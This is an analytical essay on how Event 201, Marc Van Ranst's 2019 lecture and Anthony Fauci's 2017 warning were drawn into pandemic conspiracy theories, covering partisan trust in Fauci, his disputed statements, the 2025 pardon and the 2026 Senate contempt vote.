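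The three organisers published seven recommendations on 17 January 2020, in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Call for Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020). Most are routine proposals for larger international stockpiles of medicines, more capacity to make vaccines, emergency finance, and agreements with companies about who will deliver supplies. The organisers also asked business leaders to lobby for preparedness.

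The third recommendation was to keep travel and trade going, because frightened governments tend to impose "unjustified border measures". Two months later, governments around the world did the opposite and closed their borders, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Event 201 was the plan for the response to COVID-19.

The seventh recommendation was about misinformation. The organisers wanted governments and media companies to be able to "flood media with fast, accurate, and consistent information", and the companies to make sure that "false messages are suppressed". They did not say who would decide which messages were false, or what should happen when the authorities were wrong, so a person could reasonably object to the recommendation without believing in any plot.

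### Why the planners chose a coronavirus

By 2019 a coronavirus was an obvious choice for a pandemic exercise. In 1998 the epidemiologist Donald Burke had listed coronaviruses among the serious threats to human health, because they evolve quickly and had already caused epidemics in animals. SARS, a coronavirus disease, infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. MERS, another coronavirus disease, had killed more than 840 by 2019, and neither disease had a licensed vaccine.

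Toner told FactCheck.org that the Center picked a coronavirus as "one of the believable pathogens other than flu" (*New 'Plandemic' Video Peddles Misinformation, Conspiracies*, 2020). Preparations took about 14 months, so they began in the summer of 2018.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, also built a scenario around a new coronavirus. Its planners explain in *We predicted coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that scientists agreed such a virus was a likely cause of a future epidemic.

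The timing of Event 201 looks like a less remarkable coincidence once other exercises are counted. Between January and August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise simulating an influenza pandemic that began in China. If the next pandemic had been influenza, Crimson Contagion would have looked just as suspicious. Planners often rehearse the most likely threats, so when one arrives, somebody has probably rehearsed it recently.

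### How the exercise became a "blueprint"

Gregory and McDonald's *Special Report* traced the claim that a simulation had predicted the pandemic to a post on Reddit's conspiracy forum on 22 January 2020, the day after the tweet about the Pirbright patent. Infowars then combined the two stories under a headline saying that the Gates Foundation and others had "predicted up to 65 million deaths via coronavirus". On 29 January another conspiracy website, Natural News, published an article calling the exercise a "predictive blueprint". Lead Stories' *Fake News* (2020) examined and rejected that article.

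Respectable news outlets were saying something similar. On 23 January, *Health experts issued an ominous warning about a coronavirus pandemic* (Business Insider India, 2020) said the experts' simulation "showed it could kill 65 million people". Global Health NOW's *What to Watch for in the Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020), published by Johns Hopkins, mentioned Event 201 to explain why the outbreak had not entirely surprised the Center's researchers. In March, Axios' *We should have seen the coronavirus coming* (2020) used the exercise as its first example of why the pandemic was "utterly predictable". Nautilus described the 65 million as an estimate from a panel of experts but added that the number was probably far too high.

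These journalists meant to praise Event 201's planners or to shame governments that had ignored them, but they accepted the premise that the planners had foreseen COVID-19. Readers who saw this claim in a source they trusted could reach the conspiracy theory just by asking how the planners knew.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), published on 24 January, said that the Center had made clear at the time of the exercise that its scenario was not a prediction. The Center did not expect the new virus to kill 65 million people, since the invented virus had different properties. The statement was accurate but unlikely to persuade anyone who suspected a plot, because a guilty organiser would have made the same denial. The exercise's 14 months of preparation, its public broadcast and the details its scenario got wrong are much better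 evidence of innocence.

The exercise was prominent in the theories about Gates from the start. *["Thought I'd Share First" and Other Conspiracy Theory Tweets]* 

covers tweets posted between 21 January and 8 May 2020, and the study's researchers used software to find the words that marked each stage of the discussion. In the first peak, which ended in mid-February, these included "predicted", "simulation" and "kill_65m". By late April the most distinctive words included Fauci's name.

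The study is less reliable on how many people believed any of this. It labelled about 148,000 tweets as misinformation about Gates, but by design the label included tweets that argued against the theories. In a test on hand-labelled tweets, only 56 percent of those the software flagged were flagged correctly.

### *Plandemic: Indoctornation*

The exercise reached a new audience on 18 August 2020 through *Plandemic: Indoctornation*, a 75-minute film by Mikki Willis. Tens of millions of people had seen its shorter predecessor, *Plandemic*, in May. The sequel opens with a montage of Event 201, according to The Quint, an Indian news site, and later intercuts the players' discussions of travel restrictions or misinformation with real news footage about the same subjects. David Martin, a financial analyst and the film's main speaker, comments that "nature conveniently backs itself into our architecture".

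The editing is effective because the scenario does resemble the COVID-19 pandemic. Toner explained the resemblance by saying that everything in the storyline had "happened over and over again in pandemics and epidemics". In almost any serious outbreak, governments restrict travel and rumours spread, so a competent scenario will include both.

*Fact-checking 'Plandemic 2'* (Funke, 2020) quotes Willis saying in the film that Fauci knew by January 2017 that an outbreak would come before the end of 2020, and that even Gates "knew it was coming". Willis used Event 201 to make two general warnings look like inside knowledge.

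Social media companies were ready for the sequel. Facebook stopped its users from sharing the link, even in private messages, and Twitter attached a warning to it. Funke reported that the film was attracting much less attention than the first one, although he was writing on the day of its release. The blocking probably limited the audience, but it also looked like the seventh recommendation being carried out. Willis had already used the removal of the first film as advertising, calling it "the most banned documentary of all time".

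### Older and later exercises

The Center had been holding exercises since 2001, when Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. Atlantic Storm, in 2005, simulated bioterrorism on both sides of the Atlantic, and Clade X, in May 2018, simulated the spread of an engineered virus. According to HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people*, the Clade X players failed to produce a vaccine within 20 months. The exercise took place a week after the White House official responsible for pandemics left and the national security adviser, John Bolton, disbanded that official's team.

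The Center had also published a written training scenario in 2017, about a coronavirus called SPARS that American travellers bring home from Asia in 2025. SPARS resembles COVID-19 more than Event 201's virus does in where it comes from, but its outbreak is set five years too late. In 2020 SouthGATV carried a news report on SPARS under the headline "Experts predicted a coronavirus pandemic years ago".

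Robert F. Kennedy Jr. covered two decades of such exercises in "Germ Games", a chapter of his 2021 book about Fauci. The full list is better evidence against a plot than for one, although listing the exercises together makes them look like a campaign. No smallpox attack followed Dark Winter and no engineered virus followed Clade X, so the Center's rehearsal of an event does not show that it intended the event to happen.

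People also began to interpret new exercises in light of Event 201. When the Western Standard, a Canadian news site, reported on a later Johns Hopkins exercise, it mentioned Event 201 and its 65 million simulated deaths, and called both exercises wargames. It also quoted the Center's denial that it had predicted COVID-19.

### Van Ranst's lecture in London

Marc Van Ranst, a professor at the university KU Leuven, was the Belgian government's flu commissioner during the 2009 pandemic. On 22 January 2019 he spoke for 23 minutes at Chatham House, a London research institute, at a conference marking a century since the 1918 influenza. He discussed how he had dealt with the press ten years earlier.

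The Brussels Times' *How to sell an epidemic* summarises Van Ranst's advice that an official should be "omnipresent" for the first day or days, and should promise journalists to tell them everything and always answer the phone. Journalists would then have less reason to look for other voices, and the public would hear "one voice, one message". Van Ranst had also told the press to expect seven flu deaths a day at the peak. He told the audience that this figure was conservative and true of every year, but that he had to talk about deaths to make people take the possibility seriously. Furtado (2022), in *False*, adds that Van Ranst described using the vaccination of footballers to suggest that the vaccine worked.

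Van Ranst later said the purpose was to keep people calm, and that Belgians had been less anxious than the English, French or Dutch. He also pointed out that Belgium had bought only one dose of vaccine per person when two were under discussion. This fits poorly with the idea that he was teaching officials to frighten people into buying vaccines.

Some of Van Ranst's advice is still open to criticism. Answering every call is good practice, but an official who tries to keep journalists from seeking other views makes it harder to notice when he is wrong. The death figure was accurate, but Van Ranst chose it for its effect. His joking tone, which Chatham House described as his usual way of engaging an audience, made both points sound more cynical on video than they would in a written report.

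Van Ranst's first slide listed ties to six companies, including the vaccine makers GSK, Sanofi-Pasteur and Merck. He showed this list to the audience himself, but critics treated it as a discovery. He said he worked with many firms to develop and test vaccines, and that doctors' groups paid him about €100 to €250 per seminar to speak.

### How the clips spread

The lecture attracted little public attention until Van Ranst became one of the best-known advisers on COVID-19. In 2020 someone posted long extracts on YouTube and added the words "how to sell a pandemic/vaccine" to his first slide. In mid-December Filip Dewinter, a former president of the far-right party Vlaams Belang, shared a compilation. Van Ranst replied with a link to the full lecture and wrote that he had said exactly the opposite.

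The story kept growing after the correction. In May 2022, Furtado found clips on Instagram with the claim that Van Ranst had trained world leaders to handle COVID-19 by exaggerating deaths and manipulating people into vaccination. The vaccine in the lecture is for H1N1, and its name appears on one of his slides. Van Ranst has also said that if asked in 2019 which virus would come next, he would have answered "a weird and unexpected influenza virus".

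### The threat from Jürgen Conings

In May 2021 Jürgen Conings, a Belgian soldier with far-right views, took heavy weapons from his barracks and went looking for Van Ranst. Police moved Van Ranst and his family to a safe house, where they stayed for weeks while hundreds of police and soldiers searched for Conings. Members of the public found his body in a forest on 20 June; he had shot himself.

*Virologist Marc Van Ranst confronts conspiracy theories head on*, an interview in Radboud University's magazine Vox, describes how Van Ranst spent part of this time. He joined a Telegram group of Conings's supporters under his own name, argued with them one night and signed off with "Good night warriors!" He was more surprised by a Facebook group supporting Conings, which attracted 50,000 members. He said they all thought it would be a great idea to shoot him. That is surely an exaggeration, since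 joining takes one click and some members may have been curious or merely angry with the government, but 50,000 is still a very large number for a country of 11.5 million people.

The lecture probably had little to do with the threat, since Conings's grievance was about restrictions. In a farewell letter, he complained that politicians, and now virologists too, were deciding how people should live. Van Ranst had helped to advise on nearly all of the restrictions, including lockdowns and masks, and according to Vox, that alone was enough to make many opponents of the measures hate him.

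Van Ranst's politics added to the hostility. He is openly left-wing and had been quarrelling with Flemish nationalists on Twitter since before the pandemic, so Dewinter had a reason to attack him that was unrelated to the lecture or the virus. It is hard to tell how much of the hostility was political, because many people who disliked his views also opposed the restrictions. But the lecture was available for more than a year before it became notorious, which suggests that people who already resented him found it useful against him.

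His manner probably also made things worse. He told Vox that he went after critics on Twitter because he did not want them to "gain too much ground". But he said a scientist should never debate such people on television, because viewers would assume the truth lay in the middle. He also thought there had been no time for a broad public debate before the first measures. These positions are defensible in an emergency, but they resemble the lecture's "one voice" approach. Critics who said he wanted to limit the range of opinion in the media were partly right, although the plot they alleged was invented.

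Despite the backlash, Belgium's Flemish academy gave Van Ranst a career prize for science communication in 2020, according to Read My Lips' *Marc Van Ranst*, and three Dutch universities later chose him for honorary doctorates. He doubted he would have received the doctorates if he had stayed quietly in his laboratory.

### What a rehearsal adds to a warning

Accusers could find little in a general warning to present as evidence of planning. Gates had said that a pandemic was likely, as many other people had for decades. Event 201 had a date, a guest list, hours of film and dozens of specific details, some of which were bound to match whatever happened next.

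The accusers are right in principle that a specific rehearsal that comes true is better evidence of foreknowledge than a vague one, just as a specific forecast that comes true is better evidence of skill. But the strength of that evidence depends on which details match. Someone who knew about COVID-19 in advance could have got the place, the death rate and the speed of spread right, and Event 201 got all three wrong. The details it got right, such as travel bans, rumours and falling stock markets, would follow from almost any severe respiratory pandemic.

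Van Ranst's lecture contained no forecast, so people had to cut it, retitle it and pretend it was about a different disease to make it look like foreknowledge. It showed an official explaining, with some relish, how to influence the public. The misinformation session at Event 201 had the same appeal, because both let viewers watch powerful people discuss how they would manage everyone else. A statement that the exercise was not a prediction does not address objections to that.

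*Using Data From a Short Video Social Media Platform* found 51 videos, a third of its sample, that called the 2022 monkeypox outbreak an excuse to give or require vaccines. Some of their makers cited routine government orders of smallpox vaccine, which also protects against monkeypox, as proof that officials were involved.

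## Anthony Fauci: from trusted adviser to contempt vote

Anthony Fauci's warning was more specific than Gates's because he named the presidency in which an outbreak would occur. He advised Donald Trump and then Joe Biden through the first three years of the pandemic, so Americans could judge him on his guidance to the public as well as his prediction. In April 2020, almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats trusted him, but in August 2026 a Senate committee voted along party lines to hold him in contempt of Congress.

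### The Georgetown speech

On 10 January 2017, ten days before Trump's inauguration, Fauci gave the main address at a Georgetown University forum on pandemic preparedness. In the opening, transcribed in Snopes' *Did Fauci Warn Trump in 2017 That a ‘Surprise Outbreak’ Was Coming?* (2020), he said that the new administration would have to deal with diseases already in circulation, and that "there will be a surprise outbreak" too. He based this on his 32 years at NIAID. According to Truth or Fiction, he also said he was "extraordinarily confident" that it would happen "in the next few years".

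The One Health Commission's notes from the forum, *Pandemic Preparedness in the Next Administration* (2017), record the diseases Fauci listed for each president he had served.

| President | Diseases on Fauci's list |
|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | HIV/AIDS, dengue |
| George H. W. Bush | HIV/AIDS, dengue |
| Bill Clinton | HIV/AIDS, dengue, West Nile virus, H5N1 influenza, drug-resistant infections |
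| George W. Bush | HIV/AIDS, anthrax, H5N1 influenza, SARS |
| Barack Obama | H1N1 influenza, MERS, chikungunya, Ebola, Zika, drug-resistant infections |

The list shows surprise outbreaks under only three of the five presidents, so it supports Fauci less than it seems to. The diseases listed under the first two were not new when those presidents served, and the anthrax of 2001 was a deliberate attack by mail. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Global Health Experts Advise Advance Planning for Inevitable Pandemic* (2017) exaggerated the record by reporting that all five presidents had faced pandemics early in their terms.

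His practical advice was better than his forecast. Obama had asked Congress for $1.9 billion to fight Zika in February 2016 and waited until September for the money, which Fauci called "a very painful process". Fauci wanted a standing emergency fund to prevent such delays. He also asked for disease surveillance abroad, honest communication with the public, and vaccine technologies that researchers could adapt quickly to a new germ. These technologies proved useful within four years, when the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines both used one.

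Other speakers at the forum said much the same. Bill Steiger, who had worked in the health department under George W. Bush, warned that something unexpected would pull the new health secretary away from domestic plans. Unlike Fauci, who stuck to the history, Ronald Klain was openly partisan and called Trump's views on the subject "dubious". Klain had coordinated Obama's response to Ebola and later became Biden's chief of staff.

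Fauci made a similar case after the speech, in an essay in February 2017 and at a workshop in November 2018, according to Truth or Fiction. Like Gates, he was thinking mainly about flu, and at the workshop he complained that governments were always "chasing after" the latest strain. In 2009, manufacturers had produced 162 million doses of H1N1 vaccine, most of them too late, and Americans used 90 million.

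### A warning that both sides claimed

In March 2020 people rediscovered Healio's old report of the speech, with its headline about a "surprise infectious disease outbreak". Someone posted a screenshot on Reddit's conspiracy forum on 25 March. 5NEWS found some people on Twitter using the article to support conspiracy theories and others calling it a coincidence.

Trump's critics used Fauci's speech to show that Trump had been careless. In early April, HuffPost called the speech "prescient" and cited it alongside a report that federal agencies had waited until mid-March to order large amounts of medical equipment. Salon (2020) was still using the speech this way at the end of July, under the heading that Fauci had tried to warn Trump.

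This argument has some merit, but a university lecture is weak evidence of what a president-elect knew. Three days after the speech, Obama's officials took members of Trump's incoming team through an imaginary influenza pandemic at a transition meeting. Trump's critics would have done better to rely on that meeting, because it was a direct warning to the people concerned.

Others took the speech as a confession. In August 2020 Ann Chiang, a pro-Beijing legislator in Hong Kong, posted an eight-minute video arguing that the pandemic had not started in China. Annie Lab's *Misleading* (2020) reports that she played a genuine clip of the speech and told viewers that Fauci had known about the new coronavirus by January 2017. Chiang also blurred his distinction between diseases already known and a surprise. Her Facebook post was shared more than 2,600 times. In the United States, Mikki Willis made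 a similar argument that month in his second *Plandemic* film. Miller's *Fact Check* (2021) reports that a year later the conservative channel One America News presented a different recording, from October 2019, as proof that Fauci had helped to plan the pandemic.

Fact-checkers repeatedly found that Fauci had said the words but had not predicted COVID-19. 5NEWS listened to all 37 minutes and concluded that he was describing what presidents generally face. Truth or Fiction rated the quotation true but added that people were sharing it without the context that he had said similar things for years and about other presidents.

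Trump's critics and the conspiracy theorists both mistook a general statement for a specific one. The mistake was easy to make in 2020, when Fauci, unlike the other speakers at Georgetown, was on television nearly every day.

### How Republicans lost trust in Fauci

Early in the pandemic, YouGov found that 84 percent of Republicans rated Fauci positively. It also found that 53 percent of Republicans called him "excellent", two points more than among Democrats. No politician in the survey had such strong support from both parties.

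KFF (2020), a health research organisation, has the best record of what happened next. It asked Americans how much they trusted Fauci to provide reliable information on the coronavirus. The figures below combine the answers "a great deal" and "a fair amount".

| KFF survey | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 78% | 80% | – | 77% |
| 28 August to 3 September 2020 | 68% | 86% | 71% | 48% |
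| 30 November to 8 December 2020 | 68% | 90% | 67% | 47% |
| 13 to 26 April 2022 | 53% | – | – | 25% |

From December 2020, the question was about COVID-19 vaccines rather than the virus in general. The Republican figure hardly changed with the new wording, even though a person might believe Fauci about one and not the other.

Republicans lost trust in Fauci in two stages. The larger drop, of 29 points, came between April and September 2020, as Trump turned on him. On 12 April, after Fauci said on CNN that earlier restrictions could have saved lives, Trump shared a tweet with the hashtag #FireFauci. In July Trump told Fox News that Fauci was a nice man who had "made a lot of mistakes". That month White House officials also gave reporters a list of Fauci's early statements that had turned out wrong, and the trade adviser Peter Navarro attacked him in *USA Today*. Trump and Fauci disagreed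 about how soon to reopen the country and about hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. By September, 51 percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats believed that the drug worked.

Trump's harshest attacks came later. In October he told campaign staff that people were tired of hearing from "Fauci and all these idiots". Days before the election, when a rally crowd chanted "Fire Fauci", he hinted that he might do so after the vote. KFF found almost no further loss of trust in Fauci among Republicans between September and December, perhaps because those who took their view of him from Trump had already done so.

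The timing fits the theory that Republicans were following party cues, but it doesn't prove it. People also lost jobs, schools closed and governors ordered masks during these months, and Republicans may have blamed Fauci for measures they disliked regardless of party cues. KFF's September survey allows a rough test because it also measured trust in Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, who recommended much the same restrictions but seldom contradicted Trump in public. Seventy percent of Republicans trusted her, 22 points more than trusted Fauci, while only 44 percent of Democrats did, about half as many as trusted Fauci. If people had been reacting to the policies, their trust in the two doctors should have been more similar.

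Republican trust in the CDC fell from 90 to 60 percent over the same months, slightly more than trust in Fauci, although the agency had no public feud with Trump on the scale of Fauci's. Part of the apparent reaction to Fauci must therefore have been a reaction to federal health advice in general.

In the second stage, Republican trust fell from 47 percent in December 2020 to 25 percent in April 2022, as KFF later reported. Medical Xpress' *Confidence declines in CDC and Dr. Anthony Fauci, survey finds* (2022) reports survey results from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center: 47 percent of Republicans and people leaning Republican were confident in Fauci's advice on COVID-19 in April 2021, and 36 percent in January 2022. The two organizations' questions differ, but together the results suggest that most of this second drop came after Biden's first few months in office.

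Fauci was by then Biden's chief medical adviser. Conspiracy Watch's *How Dr. Fauci Became the Face of COVID Conspiracy Theories* argues that many Trump supporters had held back while Trump employed him, and stopped doing so once he worked for a Democrat. This can only be part of the explanation, since the first drop happened under Trump. In June 2021 news organisations published thousands of Fauci's emails, and people found support in them for almost anything they already believed. Biden announced broad vaccine mandates that September. On one night in November, people on Fox News compared Fauci to Josef Mengele and Benito Mussolini.

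In the Annenberg survey, 39 percent of heavy users of conservative media such as Fox had confidence in Fauci, compared with 85 percent of those who relied on mainstream newspapers and broadcasters. People choose their news partly to suit opinions they already hold, so this gap doesn't measure Fox's effect on its audience's opinion of him. Heavy users of outlets further to the right, such as Newsmax, were if anything a little more confident in him than the Fox group, at 46 percent.

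Most Republicans thought Fauci had done more harm than good, according to a Yahoo News/YouGov poll taken after Biden took office and described in Mediaite's *Poll Shows 61 Percent of Republicans Say Dr. Anthony Fauci ‘Hurt America’*. Among all adults, 46 percent thought he had done more good than harm.

Democrats, like Republicans, were following cues when they judged Fauci. Their trust in him rose from 80 to 90 percent during 2020, even though he changed his advice on masks that year and it is hard to name a success of his that would justify the increase.

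The loss of trust had practical consequences. In a December 2020 survey by KFF (2020), 15 percent of adults said they would definitely refuse a COVID-19 vaccine. Only 16 percent of this group trusted Fauci for information about the vaccine, while 56 percent trusted Trump, whose administration had paid for the vaccines' development. Their own doctor was the only source they trusted more than Trump.

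### Statements that critics hold against him

The polls don't show whether Fauci deserved the distrust. His critics have a real case, and it is strongest where he admitted choosing his words for their effect.

In the first weeks of 2020, according to Conspiracy Watch, Fauci said that the virus was "not a major threat" to the United States, but made clear that he meant at that moment and that this could change. He had spent years telling audiences that a surprise was coming, yet when it came he did not at first recognise how serious it was. Few people did in January 2020, and having warned of a pandemic does not make anyone much better at spotting one.

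#### Masks

On 8 March 2020 Fauci told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that "there's no reason to be walking around with a mask". On 3 April the CDC advised everyone to wear a cloth mask in public. In June Fauci explained that health officials had worried about a shortage of masks for hospital staff.

Critics saw this as an admission that he had lied. They reasoned that if masks protected nurses, masks could protect shoppers too, so he had told people something false to save supplies. Many people would have accepted a plain request to leave the masks for nurses but resented what looked like a trick, and some stopped believing his later advice.

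Fauci seems to have believed his public advice on masks, and his private emails are the best evidence. On 5 February 2020 Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, asked him whether to take a mask on a trip. He wrote back that masks were mainly for infected people and that the kind sold in drugstores did little to keep the virus out. He had no reason to mislead her. He had also mentioned the mask shortage in the *60 Minutes* interview itself. Scientists then learned that people without symptoms spread the virus widely, which strengthened the argument for everyone to wear masks.

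Fauci has defended such changes in general terms. When he returned to Georgetown in 2023, he said that what scientists know in January differs from what they know in July, and that "the truth based on data will change as the data changes", according to Georgetown University's *5 Lessons Dr. Fauci Learned From the COVID-19 Pandemic*. This is a sound defence of the new advice on masks, but a weaker defence of the unqualified confidence with which he gave the old advice, when there was little evidence either way.

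#### Herd immunity

The herd-immunity figures are harder to defend. If each patient would infect R others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak begins to shrink once the immune share of the population passes 1 − 1/R. That threshold is 60 percent for an R of 2.5, 80 percent for 5, and 90 percent for 10.

In the first months of the pandemic, Fauci usually put the herd immunity threshold at 60 to 70 percent. By late 2020 he was saying 70 to 75 percent, and in December he went as high as 85. He told the *New York Times* reporter Donald McNeil that he had given the lower figure when polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer polls showed 60 percent or more, he thought "I can nudge this up a bit". He added that nobody knew the real number, but he believed it was between 70 and 90 percent.

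His defenders can say that every figure he gave was within the range scientists thought possible. A range of 70 to 90 percent corresponds to an R between 3.3 and 10, and the share who need vaccinating is higher if vaccines don't fully block infection. But he said that he had looked at opinion polls, not that his estimate of R had doubled in a month. An official who adjusts a scientific estimate to suit his audience gives them good reason to discount his next one. Van Ranst had done something similar with his figure for flu deaths, though the number he chose for effect was accurate.

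None of the figures turned out to be useful, because new variants kept infecting people who were already immune and the outbreak never ended the way the formula describes. Fauci acknowledged in 2023 that the United States had been "completely unprepared" for wave after wave of variants that evaded immunity.

#### Distancing

The six-foot distancing rule was a major reason schools stayed on part-time timetables, because many classrooms could not fit a full class at that distance. In March 2021 the CDC cut the distance to three feet for most pupils. When a House subcommittee interviewed Fauci in January 2024, he said that the six-foot rule "sort of just appeared" and that he was not aware of studies supporting it.

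Republicans treated the remark as proof that officials had invented the rule. Fauci replied at a public hearing in June that the CDC, not he, had set it, and that he had meant only that no clinical trial had tested the distance. Both statements are true. WHO recommended one metre, about half the distance, on similar evidence, so the exact number was always a judgement. Critics can fairly complain that officials presented it as firmer than that, and that Fauci, who was willing to correct Trump on television, did not say in 2020 what he told the subcommittee in 2024.

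#### "Attacks on science"

In June 2021, with the emails in the news, Fauci told MSNBC that a lot of the attacks on him "are attacks on science". In November he told CBS that his critics were really criticising science "because I represent science".

This was accurate for many of his attackers, since they also rejected vaccines that worked, but it was a bad general answer. A parent who thought the schools had stayed closed too long was not attacking science. Whether to close a school depends on how a society weighs a child's education against an older person's risk of death, and a virologist has no special authority on that.

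Emails from October 2020 made the remark look worse. Three scientists had published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed letting the virus spread among people at low risk while protecting the vulnerable. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NIAID's parent agency, wrote to Fauci that it needed a "quick and devastating published take down". Most epidemiologists thought the proposal dangerous, because nobody had a workable way to shield the vulnerable from everyone around them. Collins and Fauci were entitled to say so, but they also ran agencies that pay for much of the country's medical research, so scientists who disagreed with them had reason to keep quiet. Jay Bhattacharya, who co-wrote the declaration, became director of the NIH in 2025.

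#### Testimony on Wuhan

The accusation with the most legal weight is that Fauci lied to Congress. On 11 May 2021 Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky and a doctor, questioned him about US grants that had supported work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Fauci replied that the NIH "has not ever and does not now fund gain-of-function research" there. That July, Paul accused him of lying, and Fauci responded that Paul did not know what he was talking about.

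They were using different definitions. In its broad sense, gain-of-function research is any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Fauci was using the narrower definition in US rules, which covered only experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make a dangerous human pathogen more transmissible or deadly. In May 2024 Lawrence Tabak, then the NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term.

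Fauci's answer was therefore defensible to a specialist but misleading to most people who heard it. He could have briefly explained the definitions and let senators decide whether the narrow one was too narrow. Not doing so was a serious failing in an official accounting for public money. But it falls well short of perjury, which requires a witness to knowingly say something false. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that about an answer that was true under the government's own rules.

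### *The Real Anthony Fauci*

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. made a much larger accusation in *The Real Anthony Fauci*, published in November 2021. The book's subtitle names Bill Gates and the drug industry and refers to a "global war on democracy and public health". Kennedy accuses Fauci of suppressing cheap COVID-19 treatments, including hydroxychloroquine and the antiparasitic drug ivermectin, so that companies could sell vaccines. He also accuses Fauci of helping to carry out a coup against Western democracy. The book sold more than a million copies.

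The part of the argument about Fauci's power deserves a hearing. He directed NIAID for 38 years, and its budget in 2020 was about $5.9 billion. That gave him a hold over researchers similar to the one Arata Kochi had accused the Gates Foundation of having. A term limit for directors would be a sensible response.

Kennedy's central claims do not hold up. Large randomised trials found that neither hydroxychloroquine nor ivermectin helped COVID-19 patients, so Fauci had no cheap cure to hide. The book also devotes many pages to the idea that HIV does not cause AIDS. Kennedy says he takes no position on it, although drugs that suppress the virus have kept millions of infected people alive. The book presents Fauci's general warnings about pandemics as part of a long campaign to frighten people into accepting vaccines and surveillance, a larger version of the familiar claim that those who warned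 of a pandemic knew it was coming.

Kennedy ran for president in 2023 and 2024, first as a Democrat and then as an independent, and endorsed Trump in August 2024. The Senate confirmed him as health secretary on 13 February 2025 by 52 votes to 48. The post gave him authority over NIAID, the institute Fauci was directing when Kennedy accused him of a coup.

### Pardon and protection

Threats against Fauci began in 2020. One man went to prison for sending emails that threatened to kill Fauci and his family. The government gave Fauci guards, and he kept them after he retired at the end of 2022.

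Biden pardoned Fauci on 20 January 2025, his last day in office, before anyone had charged Fauci with a crime. Biden said the pardon was not an admission of wrongdoing. It applies to federal offences from 2014 until the day he issued it.

The pardon protected Fauci from a federal prosecution that Republicans had promised, but people who already suspected him thought an innocent man would not have needed one. Trump's officials also questioned whether Biden's pardons were valid, because his staff had often used an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature.

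Within days of returning to office, Trump ended Fauci's government security, and Fauci hired his own guards. Trump told reporters that people could not expect protection for life just because they had once worked for the government, and that he would not feel responsible if something happened to Fauci. Former officials do not usually keep guards indefinitely, but protection usually depends on the level of threat, and nothing suggested that the threats against Fauci had stopped.

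### The hearing and the contempt vote

By 2026 Rand Paul chaired the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. He had said for years that Fauci belonged in prison and had accused him of covering up the possibility that the virus escaped from a laboratory. Fauci appeared before the committee on 29 July and invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination more than 100 times.

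On 6 August the committee voted to hold him in contempt of Congress. Associated Press' *Senate committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt* (2026) reports that the vote followed party lines, with all Democrats opposed. Published counts differ, giving either 8–7 or 8–5 with some members absent.

Contempt of Congress is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. Peter Navarro, who had attacked Fauci in 2020, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon each served four months in 2024 for ignoring subpoenas from the House committee investigating the Capitol riot. In both cases the full House had voted first. Paul skipped the full Senate vote because the resolution would have needed 60 votes, which he was unlikely to get. He delivered the referral to the Justice Department by hand on the day of the committee's vote, according to Medical Economics' *Americans still trust Fauci more than Kennedy on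 public health* (2026), which adds that former prosecutors thought the lack of a full Senate vote would complicate any case.

Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, questioned whether such a referral was valid. He had support from *Wilson v. United States* (1966), in which a federal appeals court threw out contempt convictions because the Speaker had automatically passed a committee's report to prosecutors, without any check by the full House.

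### Whether a pardoned man can stay silent

Paul mainly argued that Fauci no longer had the Fifth Amendment right he was invoking. That right protects a witness from punishment but not from embarrassment, so a witness who cannot be prosecuted for what he reveals has to answer. Prosecutors use this principle when they compel someone to testify under a grant of immunity, and the Supreme Court accepted it in 1896. Paul told the committee that Fauci "faced no risk of federal prosecution" and only had to tell the truth.

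For the years the pardon covers, this is a serious argument. Time had strengthened it as well. The usual limit for federal charges is five years, so by 29 July 2026 it was already too late to charge Fauci over what he told Paul in May and July 2021, whether or not the pardon was good. (It was not too late for his testimony of 2024.)

The argument fails if Fauci still faced any real danger of prosecution, and he did. A president cannot pardon crimes under state law, and the Supreme Court has held since 1964 that the Fifth Amendment covers fear of prosecution by a state. In February 2025, 17 Republican state attorneys general had asked congressional leaders for help in pursuing Fauci under state law. The pardon itself was also in dispute. In July 2025 Paul had asked the Justice Department to prosecute Fauci despite the pardon, citing its autopen signature, which undercuts his claim a year later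 that the pardon had removed the danger.

Democrats put more weight on the danger that Fauci's new testimony would itself lead to a charge. Senator Maggie Hassan said the aim of the hearing was to wait for "any kind of misstatement" and then charge him with that, since the pardon would not cover a new false statement. Fauci said Paul wanted him to say "something, anything" that would justify putting him behind bars. They may well be right about the politics, but this is the weaker legal point, because courts do not generally let a witness refuse to testify on the ground that he might commit perjury while testifying.

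A witness who claims the privilege must reasonably fear prosecution, but prosecution need not be likely. Fauci seems to have had the better case on that point, at least for questions about Wuhan and his earlier testimony. His refusal to answer more than 100 questions is harder to defend, because judges normally consider the privilege question by question, and it would be surprising if every answer could have helped a prosecutor.

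His silence also did harm outside court, because many people assume that only the guilty refuse to answer. Brandenburg (2026), in *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department*, points out that the Supreme Court has repeatedly described protecting innocent people as one of the Fifth Amendment's basic purposes. That is good law, but it leaves the public without answers from the official who had led the response, and some of the questions were fair.

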